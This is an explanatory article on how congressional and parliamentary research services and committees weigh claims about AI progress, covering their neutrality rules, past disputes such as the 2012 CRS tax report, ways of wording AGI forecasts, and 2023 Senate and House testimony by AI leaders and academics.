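# How legislative research services and parliamentary inquiries have judged claims about AI progress

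## Who advises legislatures on AI, and how evidence reaches them

Legislatures decide how to regulate, fund and buy artificial intelligence (AI), but most of their members have no training in it. They learn about it from witnesses at hearings, lobbyists, the press and the legislature's own research staff. Claims about the future are the hardest for them to judge. Suppose the head of an AI company tells a committee that human-level AI is a few years away. Many people in the industry call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. The legislators cannot test the claim, and the witness knows far more about the technology than they do and also sells it. They still have to decide whether to believe it, because a law can take years to write and pass, and they would have to start well before the forecast date.

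### The research services and the committees

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is part of the Library of Congress and describes itself as "shared staff" to members and committees. According to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a June 2026 article in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, Congress set up CRS's forerunner in 1914 to answer reference questions and expanded its role to policy analysis in 1970. Only members and their staff can place requests, and CRS makes no policy recommendations (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Its analysts, lawyers and librarians also publish reports on their own initiative. CRS says a central office reviews their work for objectivity and accuracy before it goes out.

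The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor. It also writes technology assessments, which are studies of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy choices it raises. Congress used to have a separate agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. GAO began doing assessments in 2002, according to its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021). Its science and technology team dates from 2019 and grew from 49 staff that year to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Members and committees can request an assessment, a statute can require one, and GAO often starts one itself. An assessment may set out "policy options", which are possible actions that GAO lists without endorsing any of them. GAO does make recommendations when it audits federal agencies, and the science team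 made 210 in its audits between 2019 and early 2025.

In London, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both Houses with 13 permanent staff and produces roughly 30 major briefings a year, according to its head, Oliver Bennett. PhD students on three-month fellowships do much of the research and drafting, and the finished briefings contain no conclusions or recommendations from POST, according to *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026). The House of Commons Library is larger and quicker. Its roughly 100 researchers answer over 20,000 requests a year, according to *The work of Research* by the Library's director of research, Dickson (2025). Under the Library's *Editorial policy*, a briefing's authors and the director of research decide what goes into it, and other staff review it. The House of Lords Library briefs members on every major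 item of business and takes thousands of enquiries a year, according to its *Research Briefings* page.

A select committee is a cross-party group of legislators that picks a subject, takes evidence and publishes findings. Its members may recommend whatever they can agree on. Bennett notes that the government has to respond.

### What happens to a claim on each route

Asking a research service is the fastest way for a legislator to check a claim such as that AI will match people at most office work within five years. In Congress, a member's aide sends CRS the question with a deadline, and the deadline largely determines what comes back. Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, told a House committee in June 2026 that if an office wants a fully cited memo but leaves too little time for one, CRS may call back and ask "what is the urgent thing that your boss needs to know?" (Committee on House Administration,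 *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*). The Commons Library also receives some enquiries with only a few hours to spare, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). In that time a researcher can usefully find out who has made the forecast, who disputes it and what each side cites, but can't do anything close to a full investigation.

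These answers are also confidential. The Congressional Research Service's *Majority Questions for the Record* (2023) reports that CRS experts held over 57,000 consultations by telephone and email in fiscal year 2022, compared with 988 written products of 12 pages or fewer. For fiscal year 2024, First Branch Forecast reports 75,000 custom responses and about 1,000 new reports. Most of what CRS tells Congress about AI forecasts therefore never reaches the public, so anyone judging its record must rely on the small published part.

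A POST briefing takes three to six months. Anyone in Parliament can suggest a topic. Staff rank the suggestions by how useful they are to members, how timely they are, how much POST's method would add and whether a library already covers the subject. POST then takes a shortlist to a board of parliamentarians and scientists. Bennett describes the steps that follow. POST first invites contributions from researchers and others, usually for six to eight weeks. The fellow spends the first three weeks on the literature and the scope, and interviews at most 15 people between weeks two and five. A draft is ready by week eight. Outside reviewers receive it by week ten and have ten working days to comment on its accuracy, impartiality and focus. Bennett and a professional editor go over it in week 13.

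The outside reviewers include every contributor the briefing mentions by name or institution. If the briefing named the company that contributed the five-year forecast, that company would see the draft before publication, as would academics and the government department concerned. This protects the company from misquotation and gives its critics the same chance to object.

GAO's procedure is more extensive. The team first writes a design that lists its research questions, the information it needs and the limits of its method. It then consults agencies and outside experts, often by bringing the experts together for a meeting. GAO has had a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine since 2001 for help finding suitable experts. After the team collects the evidence, it agrees with its internal advisers on what the evidence supports. An independent analyst traces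 the information in the draft back to its sources, and federal agencies and outside experts comment on the draft. GAO also requires its employees to certify every two weeks that they remain independent of the subject they are working on.

The tracing step would probably not stop the five-year claim, because it can confirm that an executive made the forecast but not whether the forecast is sound. That judgment depends on the experts and on the evidence the team set out to collect at the start.

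GAO also publishes quicker, two-page "Science & Tech Spotlights," which typically take three months, and its experts can answer a technical question in as little as 24 hours. GAO reports that these experts gave congressional staff more than 67 technical consultations on AI in 2023 and 2024.

Of these routes, only a select committee inquiry lets legislators question the person making the claim. The committee publishes its terms of reference and a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. Staff read the submissions, and members then question chosen witnesses, normally in public. An executive may give the five-year forecast one week and a sceptical professor may dispute it the next, with both transcripts published online. Staff prepare a draft report for the chair, and the members amend it in private and publish the version they can agree on. The government replies, by convention within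 two months. The whole process commonly takes most of a year. Witnesses at congressional hearings face the same kind of questioning, but the hearings often end with a transcript and no agreed findings, so it can be hard to tell what the committee as a whole thought of a forecast.

AI models have improved so quickly since 2023 that a briefing can be accurate when published and misleading a year later, with nothing on the page to show that it is out of date. The Commons Library updates its briefings often. POST does not normally update its publications, according to its *Editorial policy*, and the House of Lords Library warns readers that its briefings may not reflect later changes.

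### Present ability, forecasts and harm

Witnesses often combine claims that need different evidence. For example, a witness might say, "Our systems already write most of our code, they will do the work of a scientist by 2028, and they could then help someone build a weapon." That sentence contains a statement about present ability, a capability forecast and a prediction of harm.

Researchers can test claims about what AI can already do, and CRS has done so in a small way. At the June 2026 hearing, Representative Stephanie Bice recalled that the service had tried six language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) on summarising bills, and that they had failed to do it accurately. Donfried told members that she was not confident in the accuracy of AI models' analysis and would prefer them to come to CRS. The trial directly tested a task that CRS staff know well, so it is better evidence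 on that task than anyone's general impression of AI. The result applies to those six models, used in that way, and is not strong evidence about the following year's models.

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI will be able to do by a given date, and nobody can test it before then. Legislators can ask what trend the witness is extending, whether it has held so far, how the witness's earlier forecasts turned out, and what exactly would make this one correct. The last question usually gets too little attention. Two witnesses can differ by a decade on when AGI will arrive because one means software that passes examinations and the other means a machine that can do any job.

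For an AI system to cause harm, it has to be capable of something dangerous, someone has to use it that way or fail to control it, and existing safeguards have to fail. An engineer may be an excellent witness on the first step but know no more than a well-read amateur about the others, which biologists, police officers or military planners understand better. Someone can also accept a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon but doubt that it will cause a catastrophe, or doubt the forecast and still worry about systems already on sale.

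GAO's method draws part of this distinction. Its handbook groups example objectives under a technology's status and the obstacles to its development, the opportunities and challenges its use may bring, and the policy implications. It has no separate heading for when a capability will arrive. This omission matters little for most of GAO's subjects, such as irrigation and wireless networks, which change at a pace assessors can follow. It matters more for AI, because the arrival date is often what legislators most want to know.

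### Who gets heard

Members of a British select committee choose which witnesses to invite, usually from names suggested by their staff, who search the written submissions, read on their own and ask around. Bennett writes that committee teams also ask POST for help identifying witnesses. POST advertises its own calls for contributors to every higher education institution in the UK. In Congress, the committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, controls most of the witness list, and the minority gets a smaller share. Legislative staff can influence a hearing without appearing at it. GAO helped committees prepare for hearings on science and technology 15 times in about two years, sometimes by drafting questions for the witnesses.

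Open calls for evidence draw responses from people who notice them and have time to write, so the responses are not a cross-section of opinion. A large company with a policy department can answer every call that concerns it. Invitations are also biased. For advice on its handbook in 2019, GAO listed experts from its past reports, the literature and other experts' recommendations. It then chose among them by earlier service on expert panels, leadership positions and relevant publications, aiming to balance sectors and specialities. These criteria are sensible, but they favour people whom the experts already know. In a field as young as advanced AI, some of the best-informed people are junior employees who have never been invited to join a panel.

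Access to legislators does not guarantee influence either. A 2023 systematic review by Mathieu Ouimet and colleagues, cited by Bennett, found that legislators use evidence to make decisions, to think a subject through, and symbolically, to serve a strategic or political aim. Studies also show that legislators are more likely to use evidence when they know and trust the person providing it. That favours a legislature's own staff, and presumably also company executives who visit often and get on well with legislators. It is harder to establish how much weight testimony carries in practice, at least in Washington. First Branch Forecast notes that hardly anyone has placed researchers in congressional offices to watch how staff use information, and that offices discourage staff from answering surveys.

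### The informed but interested witness

Legislatures have good reason to invite AI companies to give evidence, because company staff use models months before the public does. They know how the latest training runs went, how much computing power is on order and which problems remain unsolved. Academics who work from published results are studying the recent past, which can be a poor guide in this field. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, see some models before release, but they depend on the companies for access.

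AI companies that advise legislators also gain or lose by what legislators believe. A forecast of rapid progress helps a company raise money, recruit staff and argue for faster data centre permits. Warnings of danger can also help it if they lead to rules that a rich company can afford to follow and a small rival cannot. Critics call this regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they govern. But a company that expects strict regulation has a reason to play down both its progress and the risk. Because these interests can bias claims in either direction, a legislator cannot correct for them with a fixed adjustment, such as doubling every timeline an executive gives.

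Independent witnesses also have interests. Professors have reputations tied to earlier predictions, and some take research money from the companies. Campaigners need the public to stay worried. These interests give a committee reason to ask every witness for evidence that an outsider can check, such as a test result, a measured trend or a forecast made three years earlier. They do not show that a given claim is false, and an executive with a great deal of money at stake may be right about the date.

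## Neutrality rules and the wording of disputed forecasts

CRS, GAO and the British research staff must write about disputed claims without appearing to take a side. Their neutrality rules predate the current argument about AI and mostly concern policy advice. It is less clear how they apply to forecasts.

### What the rules forbid

The law setting out CRS's duties, in the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, requires the service to work "without partisan bias" and tells the Librarian of Congress to give it "complete research independence". It does not ban recommendations. When a committee asks, CRS must help it with "determining the advisability" of a bill and "estimating the probable results". Someone who read only the statute would expect CRS to make predictions and say which bills were wise.

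The ban on recommendations comes from CRS's own policy. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review of how the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's former technology agency, wrote its reports, called the ban an "almost outright prohibition" and contrasted it with GAO, which made recommendations routinely. The ban covers advice on what Congress should do, so it does not stop CRS from printing a forecast such as "AGI will probably not arrive by 2031" if an analyst can support it.

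POST's rule against drawing conclusions is stricter. A POST author could quote a professor who held that view of AGI but could not state it as POST's own view. The Commons and Lords Libraries also give members impartial research and let them draw their own conclusions.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 for early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the agency, which produced about 750 reports and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Roger Herdman, OTA's director in the early 1990s, told Reppert in *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move* that the agency's job was to bring Congress "data, conclusions, and options--not recommendations,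 but options". He added that the agency could not afford to look 10 or 20 years ahead. A chairman of the board wrote in an OTA document that political judgments were "properly left to us".

In practice OTA was less strict. The five staff members who carried out the 1993 review found no law or written policy against recommendations, and they called the belief in one "in-house folklore". They read 18 reports that OTA's managers picked as examples of good work, and found explicit or implicit recommendations in seven. In their view, only three of the 18 contained policy advice that the evidence properly supported.

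The review also suggests that neutrality is hard to recognise. The OTA team and a group of four former congressional staff both assessed ten of the reports. Each group found lapses of objectivity in five, but only two of those were the same. Overall, they agreed about four of the ten reports, fewer than the five they would have agreed about on average if each had picked five at random. The sample is tiny, but the readers were experienced and were trying to be fair.

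OTA's best-known dispute is a closer parallel to AI forecasts than most policy arguments are, because it was over whether a technology would work. After President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against ballistic missiles, in 1983, OTA published a critical study, and the Congressional Research Service has described the reaction. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of putting "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director praised the study and told him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. In 2016 Representative Rush Holt defended OTA for saying that the technology would not work as claimed, which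 he said had been "pretty clear" to the agency.

Bias was not the main charge against OTA when Congress closed it in 1995. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, argued that CRS and GAO could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed a House proposal to move OTA's functions to CRS, which it thought would harm CRS. Other critics said OTA was too slow, since its full studies often took 18 months or more. But the suspicion of bias lasted. The same history cites a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* that called this suspicion the most significant reason Republicans opposed reviving the agency.

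Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, drew the lesson from the closure in 2006 that both parties must oversee such an agency closely, so that they share the credit or blame for its work. Managers at CRS apparently drew a more defensive lesson. Roll Call's *Both Sides Claim Victory in CRS Revision of Tax Report* (2012) reported a chilling effect at CRS after Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House in 1995, promised to cut spending on congressional research agencies. In the article, Daniel Schuman, a former CRS attorney, said that managers saw the danger in "pure analysis" and pushed analysts towards "a survey of what people think". This is one former employee's account, but many official briefings treat disputed forecasts this way.

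GAO's "policy options" follow OTA's stated preference for options over recommendations. GAO wrote in the plan for its new science team that the options would give members "a broader base of information". Under GAO's 2021 handbook, a team may compare the options' costs, legal implications and chances of unintended consequences but should not rank them overall. The team must also word its policy objective to avoid favouring one course of action from the start.

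### The 2012 paper on tax rates

A 2012 dispute showed that CRS can get into trouble over a finding. On 14 September, less than two months before a presidential election, it gave Congress a paper on top tax rates since 1945 by Thomas Hungerford, one of its public finance specialists. Hungerford had found no correlation between those rates and economic growth, which suited Democrats and contradicted standard Republican economic theory.

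Roll Call's *Emails Reveal GOP Concerns About Withdrawn CRS Tax Rate Report* (2012) says that an aide to Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, wrote to CRS that the tax rate report's method was unsound, that partisans were misusing the result, and that "a retraction should be considered". A senior CRS employee then told a colleague, "Now they are asking for the report to come down." CRS withdrew the report on 28 September. Weisman's *Nonpartisan Tax Report Withdrawn After G.O.P. Protest* (2012) says that it did so against the advice of its economic team's leadership.

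McConnell's spokesman said that suggesting a retraction was "a far cry from demanding" one. Representative Sander Levin disagreed. In a letter to CRS that the Ways and Means Committee Democrats published, he wrote that the service's value depended on its analysts' "freedom from political pressure". Mary Mazanec, the director of CRS, replied that it had never withdrawn a report "solely at the direction" of a congressional office, which does not rule out that pressure played some part. She would not say whether any office had asked for the withdrawal, because CRS keeps its dealings with congressional offices confidential.

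CRS reissued the paper on 13 December with the same conclusion and a longer account of the method. Roll Call compared the two versions and found that Hungerford's phrase "the very rich" had become "high-income tax payers". "There is no conclusive evidence" had become "this analysis finds no conclusive evidence", which leaves open that another analysis might find some. A CRS spokeswoman said that careful word choice, qualified assertions and a balanced tone were part of objective analysis.

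Both parties welcomed the new version, but the Democrats soon dropped its qualifications. The Ways and Means Committee Democrats' *CRS Report Reconfirms* (2012) announced that tax cuts for the wealthy do not promote economic growth, which is a much stronger claim than saying one analysis had found no conclusive evidence of a relationship. An analyst who hedges a sentence about AGI should expect some readers to drop the hedge.

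### Six ways to write "AGI within five years"

An analyst who wants to avoid a dispute like Hungerford's has at least six ways to handle a forecast that AGI will arrive within five years. The sentences in the table are invented, as are Jane Smith and Acme AI. The right-hand column describes a hypothetical busy legislator who reads only the sentence in that row and must decide whether to start work on an AI licensing bill that would take three years to pass.

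| Device | Constructed sentence | What the member might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute it to a named person | "Jane Smith, chief executive of Acme AI, told the committee in March that AGI will arrive within five years." | Start now if Smith seems trustworthy. Otherwise wait. |
| Give the range of views | "Forecasts of AGI range from within five years to several decades, and some researchers doubt that it will ever arrive." | Nobody knows, so the bill can wait. |
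| Start from the disputed definition | "Researchers do not agree on what AGI means, which makes it hard to compare forecasts of its arrival." | The idea is too vague to legislate about. |
| Report only present capability | "AI models can complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a day, but people still have to check the results." | AI is a useful tool, and existing law may be enough. |
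| State a conditional | "If AI models keep improving at their recent rate, they could match people at most cognitive tasks within five years." | AGI could arrive soon, so work on the bill should begin. |
| Leave the forecast out | "Businesses are adopting AI quickly, and members may wish to consider its effects on privacy and employment." | Privacy and jobs are the issues to work on. |

Attribution is the easiest of these to defend, because a transcript proves that Smith made the forecast. The reader also learns that she runs an AI company and can allow for her interest. But the sentence leaves out whether most specialists agree with her, what evidence she has and how her earlier forecasts turned out. The analyst also chooses whom to name, and a famous chief executive will impress more readers than an unknown engineer who holds the same view.

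The range shows that experts disagree and by how much, but the most extreme forecasters set both ends. It would be equally accurate whether 5% or 95% of specialists expected AGI within five years. It would also stay accurate if most of them brought their forecasts forward by a decade, as long as a few kept theirs at the far end.

Witnesses mean different things by AGI, so it is sensible for an analyst to start with the definition, but stopping there is an evasion. Smith might expect that software will be able to do most office work within five years, but that machines will be able to do every job only in twenty. An analyst who asked her could print both dates, and the member could then decide which kind of machine the bill was about.

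Outsiders can check claims about present capability, which analysts are probably better at describing than future capability. The OTA reviewers rated reports that began from an existing problem higher than those that began from a new technology, and suggested that current problems may be easier to understand than future ones. Only five of the reports began from a technology, so the reviewers put little weight on this finding. A description of capability at a single date can't show the rate of change, but adding what the best models could do a year earlier would give readers some idea of it.

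The conditional shows the reader that the forecast depends on a trend continuing, but not how likely that is, and "could" is compatible with a chance of 5% or 80%. Readers may also forget the "if", as the Democrats forgot Hungerford's qualification. The analyst can reduce this problem by saying how long the trend has lasted and what might end it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

An analyst may have good reasons to leave out a forecast, such as that it is speculative or not relevant to a member's question. But a reader of the last sentence in the table would not know the forecast existed, and so would not think to look into it. The GAO handbook partly addresses this problem by advising teams to record what they excluded from a study. One line saying that the briefing does not cover forecasts of AGI would be enough.

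All six sentences could be true at once, and an analyst could write every one of them whether they privately gave Smith's forecast an 80% chance or a 2% chance. The member therefore learns nothing about what the analyst believes after weeks of reading. The choice of sentence still matters because only the conditional gives the member a clear reason to start the bill now, so an analyst can affect what a legislature does without recommending anything.

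### False balance

False balance means presenting a minority view as if it were as common or as well supported as the majority view. Suppose 90 of 100 specialists think AGI is unlikely within five years and ten think it likely. A briefing that quotes one person from each group will lead many readers to believe the field is evenly split. If the numbers were reversed, the same briefing would exaggerate support for the sceptics.

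The analyst could say how much weight each view deserves, but would need a way to decide. Counting the experts on each side is simple, but the ten who expect AGI soon might be the only ones who have worked with unreleased models, or they might own shares in the companies that make them, or both. The analyst could instead judge the experts by past accuracy, access to the newest systems or independence from the industry. Each method might give a different answer, and some of the experts will object whichever one the analyst picks.

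Many of the congressional staff whom the OTA reviewers consulted thought that an agency must sometimes take a position. When the evidence overwhelmingly favours one option, they said, OTA "owes the Congress an honest statement" to that effect. Holt's defence of the missile study rests on the same idea. If an agency's experts are confident that something will not work, a balanced list of opinions would mislead the people who have to pay for it.

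A more basic reply is that an unweighted list also depends on judgment. In a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars that the Congressional Research Service quotes, Richard Sclove argued that OTA sometimes gave the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, and so obscured the value judgments in how it framed a study. A participant in the OTA review's workshop similarly said that analysts make such judgments at every step, including when they choose data. Someone who lists three views of AGI, for example, has decided that a fourth does not belong. On this argument, analysts should say how much weight they give each view and why, so that readers can disagree.

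The best argument for neutrality is that legislatures lack impartial advice. One former OTA project director argued that Congress already had enough advocates, so "no OTA report can be too even-handed". A congressional staffer added that OTA, unlike Congress, was not accountable for what it said. Peha wrote that many members do not want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of the pros and cons. A research service is also useful to both parties only while both trust it. The missile defence dispute suggests that even a technical verdict can look partisan once one party has adopted the technology. If experienced readers could not agree on which OTA reports were biased, an analyst who gives AGI a 10% chance within five years cannot count on both parties to accept that figure as fair.

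These objections are stronger against recommendations than against forecasts. A member choosing between options still needs to know how likely each outcome is. Congress already accepts such estimates from the Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency that projects what bills will cost. But budget forecasters can check their methods against decades of past budgets, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting AGI. The evidence on when AGI will arrive is also far from overwhelming, so the exception that OTA's congressional readers allowed would not cover it. A single confident percentage from CRS or POST would overstate current knowledge.

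The GAO handbook describes several ways to show how much weight claims deserve without asking readers to rely on one analyst's opinion. A team can give low, middle and high estimates, or describe a best, a likely and a worst case. For a report on climate engineering, a GAO team rated the maturity of selected technologies on a standard readiness scale. The handbook also mentions the Delphi method as a possible way to find areas of consensus. In this method, researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds and show them the group's earlier answers.

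In an invented example, an analyst who put Smith's forecast to such a panel might write, "We asked 20 specialists when software will be able to do most office jobs. Three thought it more likely than not within five years, and two of those three work for AI companies." The passage recommends nothing, but the reader learns the size of the minority, what its members mean by AGI and what interest some of them have. The result still depends heavily on who picked the specialists, because a panel made up mostly of company researchers could produce a very different count from one made up mostly of professors. The analyst who chose between them would be making much of the judgment that the neutrality rules discourage.

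## Company leaders before Congress and the first US briefings, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the people building such systems were testifying in Congress about what would come next. CRS, Congress's own research service, published an overview of AI for members in August 2023, so readers can compare what it said about timing with what the witnesses said.

### Altman and Marcus in May

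Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, appeared before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law on 16 May. He appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of current AI methods.

Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for the approach to AGI, not for existing models, and added, "this may take a long time. I'm not sure." Near the end of the hearing, he said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that better models would come soon and AGI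 much later. He cited no trend or test result for either, and no senator asked him when he expected AGI.

Marcus, the sceptic, gave the only estimate that day of when AGI would arrive. He said "We're not that close to artificial general intelligence" and, while arguing that it would eventually replace a large share of human jobs, added "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He gave that figure in passing, and was less sure when Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, asked him how soon AI might become self-aware or learn to improve itself. Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, and that much greater self-improvement "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years", because researchers had yet to invent some of the basic methods. The possibility of self-improvement within two years made the 50-year estimate less reassuring, since an AI that could improve itself might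 bring AGI forward considerably.

The senators had little technical evidence, and the discussion of Altman's credibility was mostly about his character. Marcus, who sat next to Altman, volunteered that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI. Blumenthal said that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". He had already met Altman privately, but the transcript doesn't record what Altman told him. These details make it more likely that Altman believed what he said, but they have little bearing on whether he was right.

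### Amodei's two to three years

Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) warned that within two to three years (2025 or 2026) AI systems might be able to help many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack. He gave no date for AGI and called the long-term risks "abstract and distant", which made them hard to legislate about.

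Amodei began his argument with three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training algorithms was doubling roughly every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over his two-to-three-year timeframe.

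Amodei treated this product as a rough measure of a system's "power or intelligence". This is the weakest step in his argument, because 30 times the computing need not make a model 30 times better at biology, or better by any amount the formula can predict. He supported it by saying that at OpenAI in 2018 he had helped document a trend of smooth improvement, and that he had seen it hold many times since. That is a real track record, but his testimony included no graph or list of past predictions that a senator's staff could check.

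Amodei based the link to biological weapons on a study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts over the previous six months. They examined whether AI could supply the difficult steps in causing biological harm, which a person could not learn from Google or a textbook. They found that existing systems could supply some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI systems would be able to supply all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

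Amodei described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. There are obvious reasons not to publish the details of such work, but without them outside scientists could not tell how many steps the models had managed or whether earlier models had managed fewer. He reported only one measurement, of 2023 systems, so he had to base his estimate of how fast they would improve on the general trend in computing.

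A second witness, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cited a published experiment on the same danger. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) quotes a report that in one hour chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and explained how to produce them. This supports Amodei's claim that the danger had begun to appear. But the quoted passage includes no comparison with how far the students would have got using a search engine, so it is weak evidence of how much the chatbots added.

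In his opening remarks, before Amodei spoke, Blumenthal told the witnesses that "a number of you have put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Amodei had written two to three years, and only if nobody put safeguards in place. Blumenthal was sympathetic and had read the testimony, but he left out the later date and the condition, much as the Democrats had left out Hungerford's qualifications about tax cuts.

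Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, was more interested in who controlled the technology. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108* records that he asked Amodei about reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for at least a 10% stake, and Amodei agreed that they were broadly correct. This was a fair question for a company witness, but Hawley used the answer to ask what Google might do with Anthropic's models and did not connect it to the forecast.

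### Bengio and Russell on human-level AI

At the July hearing, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal gave the year's most direct academic testimony on when AI would match people. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the senators that he had once expected human-level AI, meaning AI at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks, in a few decades to a century. He now thought it plausible "within a few years to a couple of decades", or by about 2043 at the latest.

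Bengio relied mostly on expert judgment. ChatGPT had surprised him, and he said that Hinton and LeCun had shortened their estimates too. Hinton thought researchers probably had all the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning. Bengio's own research suggested to him that a breakthrough there could be close. It is significant that three such distinguished people changed their minds, but this also shows that their earlier estimates were poor, which is a reason for caution about the new ones.

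Bengio's spoken statement was vaguer. He told the subcommittee that human-level intelligence could be "within a few years or decades", and a listener could reasonably have taken "decades" to mean 40 years. His argument does not depend on a precise date, however. He worried about the five-year case because governments and scientists would probably need longer than that to prepare. If the harm could be severe enough, even a modest chance of AGI by 2028 would justify starting to prepare in 2023. He did not say how large he thought the chance was, so senators could not compare this danger with others.

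Russell gave no date of his own. He defined AGI more strictly than Bengio, as machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension", and reported other people's forecasts:

- Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would not be surprised by "something like AGI or AGI-like in the next decade".
- Hinton had moved from 30 to 50 years or more to between 5 and 20.
- An unnamed leading researcher, quoted in a newspaper article by the investor Ian Hogarth, thought it "possible from now onwards".

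Russell added that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt that AGI was much closer than previously thought. But he thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce it. The language models of the time had no memory beyond the text they were processing and could not deliberate at length before answering, so they struggled with complex plans. He thought the field still needed systems with a consistent internal picture of the world, learning that builds on itself as science does, and planning over long periods. These would require several conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody could say when those would come.

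Russell could be right about AGI and Amodei right about biology, because a model could become dangerously helpful to a would-be bioterrorist long before it matched people at everything. They differed more over how far progress could be predicted. Amodei called it predictable, but Russell noted that specialists could not even agree on GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. One team at Microsoft saw "sparks" of AGI in it, while other researchers had dismissed language models in general as "stochastic parrots", which recombine text without understanding it.

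Russell still wanted Congress to act, and told a story to explain why. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Blumenthal repeated the story. It is a good warning against ruling out a breakthrough, but one example cannot show how often pessimistic predictions are wrong.

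### Musk's forecast in the House

A shorter timeline came up at a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on how the Pentagon should use AI. According to Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI*, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told the witnesses that Elon Musk had said in a conversation with the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, that AGI was "five to six years away". That would mean 2028 or 2029. Khanna said the timeline had surprised him and asked the witnesses for theirs.

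None of the three accepted Musk's forecast. Klon Kitchen, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called AGI within five years "aspirational". Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, said the answer was "obviously not five years". She did think AI was heading toward AGI, because the newest models could do some tasks that nobody had trained them for. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, called the subject a "distraction" from learning to apply existing AI. Fox News reported that all three expected AGI to take longer than Musk did, but it quoted no alternative date from any of them.

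The exchange is weak evidence about AGI because Musk was not there to explain his forecast, Khanna relayed it without any reasoning, and the quoted replies added little. It is better evidence about the industry. Wang ran an AI company and had at least as much reason as Musk to promote the technology, but he told a committee that buys it to focus on present uses. That advice could also have suited a company that already had products to sell. Altman had declined to give a date, and Amodei had given one for something much narrower than AGI. Anyone who told a member in the summer of 2023 that AI executives expected AGI within a few years would have been wrong about most of those who testified.

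### What CRS told members

On 4 August, ten days after the July hearing, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) published *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a 12-page overview for the 118th Congress. Its author, Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, defined AI as computerised systems that work "in ways commonly thought to require intelligence", such as learning and solving problems. Harris did not mention AGI, give a date for any future capability, or include a forecast from Altman, Amodei, Musk or any other company leader.

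The phrase "general-purpose AI" could have misled a member who had also followed the hearings. Harris wrote that people had used it to describe the models behind tools like ChatGPT, meaning that users can adapt them to many tasks. Those models were already on sale, but Russell had used almost the same phrase, "general-purpose artificial intelligence", as another name for AGI, which might be decades away.

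Harris relied mainly on the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of measurements, to describe AI progress. The 2023 edition reported that yearly improvement on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) "continues to be marginal". It also said AI was starting to speed up science, with examples from fusion research and antibody design, and that the newest large models could do things "unimagined a decade ago". This is stronger evidence than most of what the witnesses offered, because anyone could look up the results. But a small gain on a test can mean either that progress has slowed or that models were already close to full marks. Harris did not say which, though the two explanations imply very different things about the next few years.

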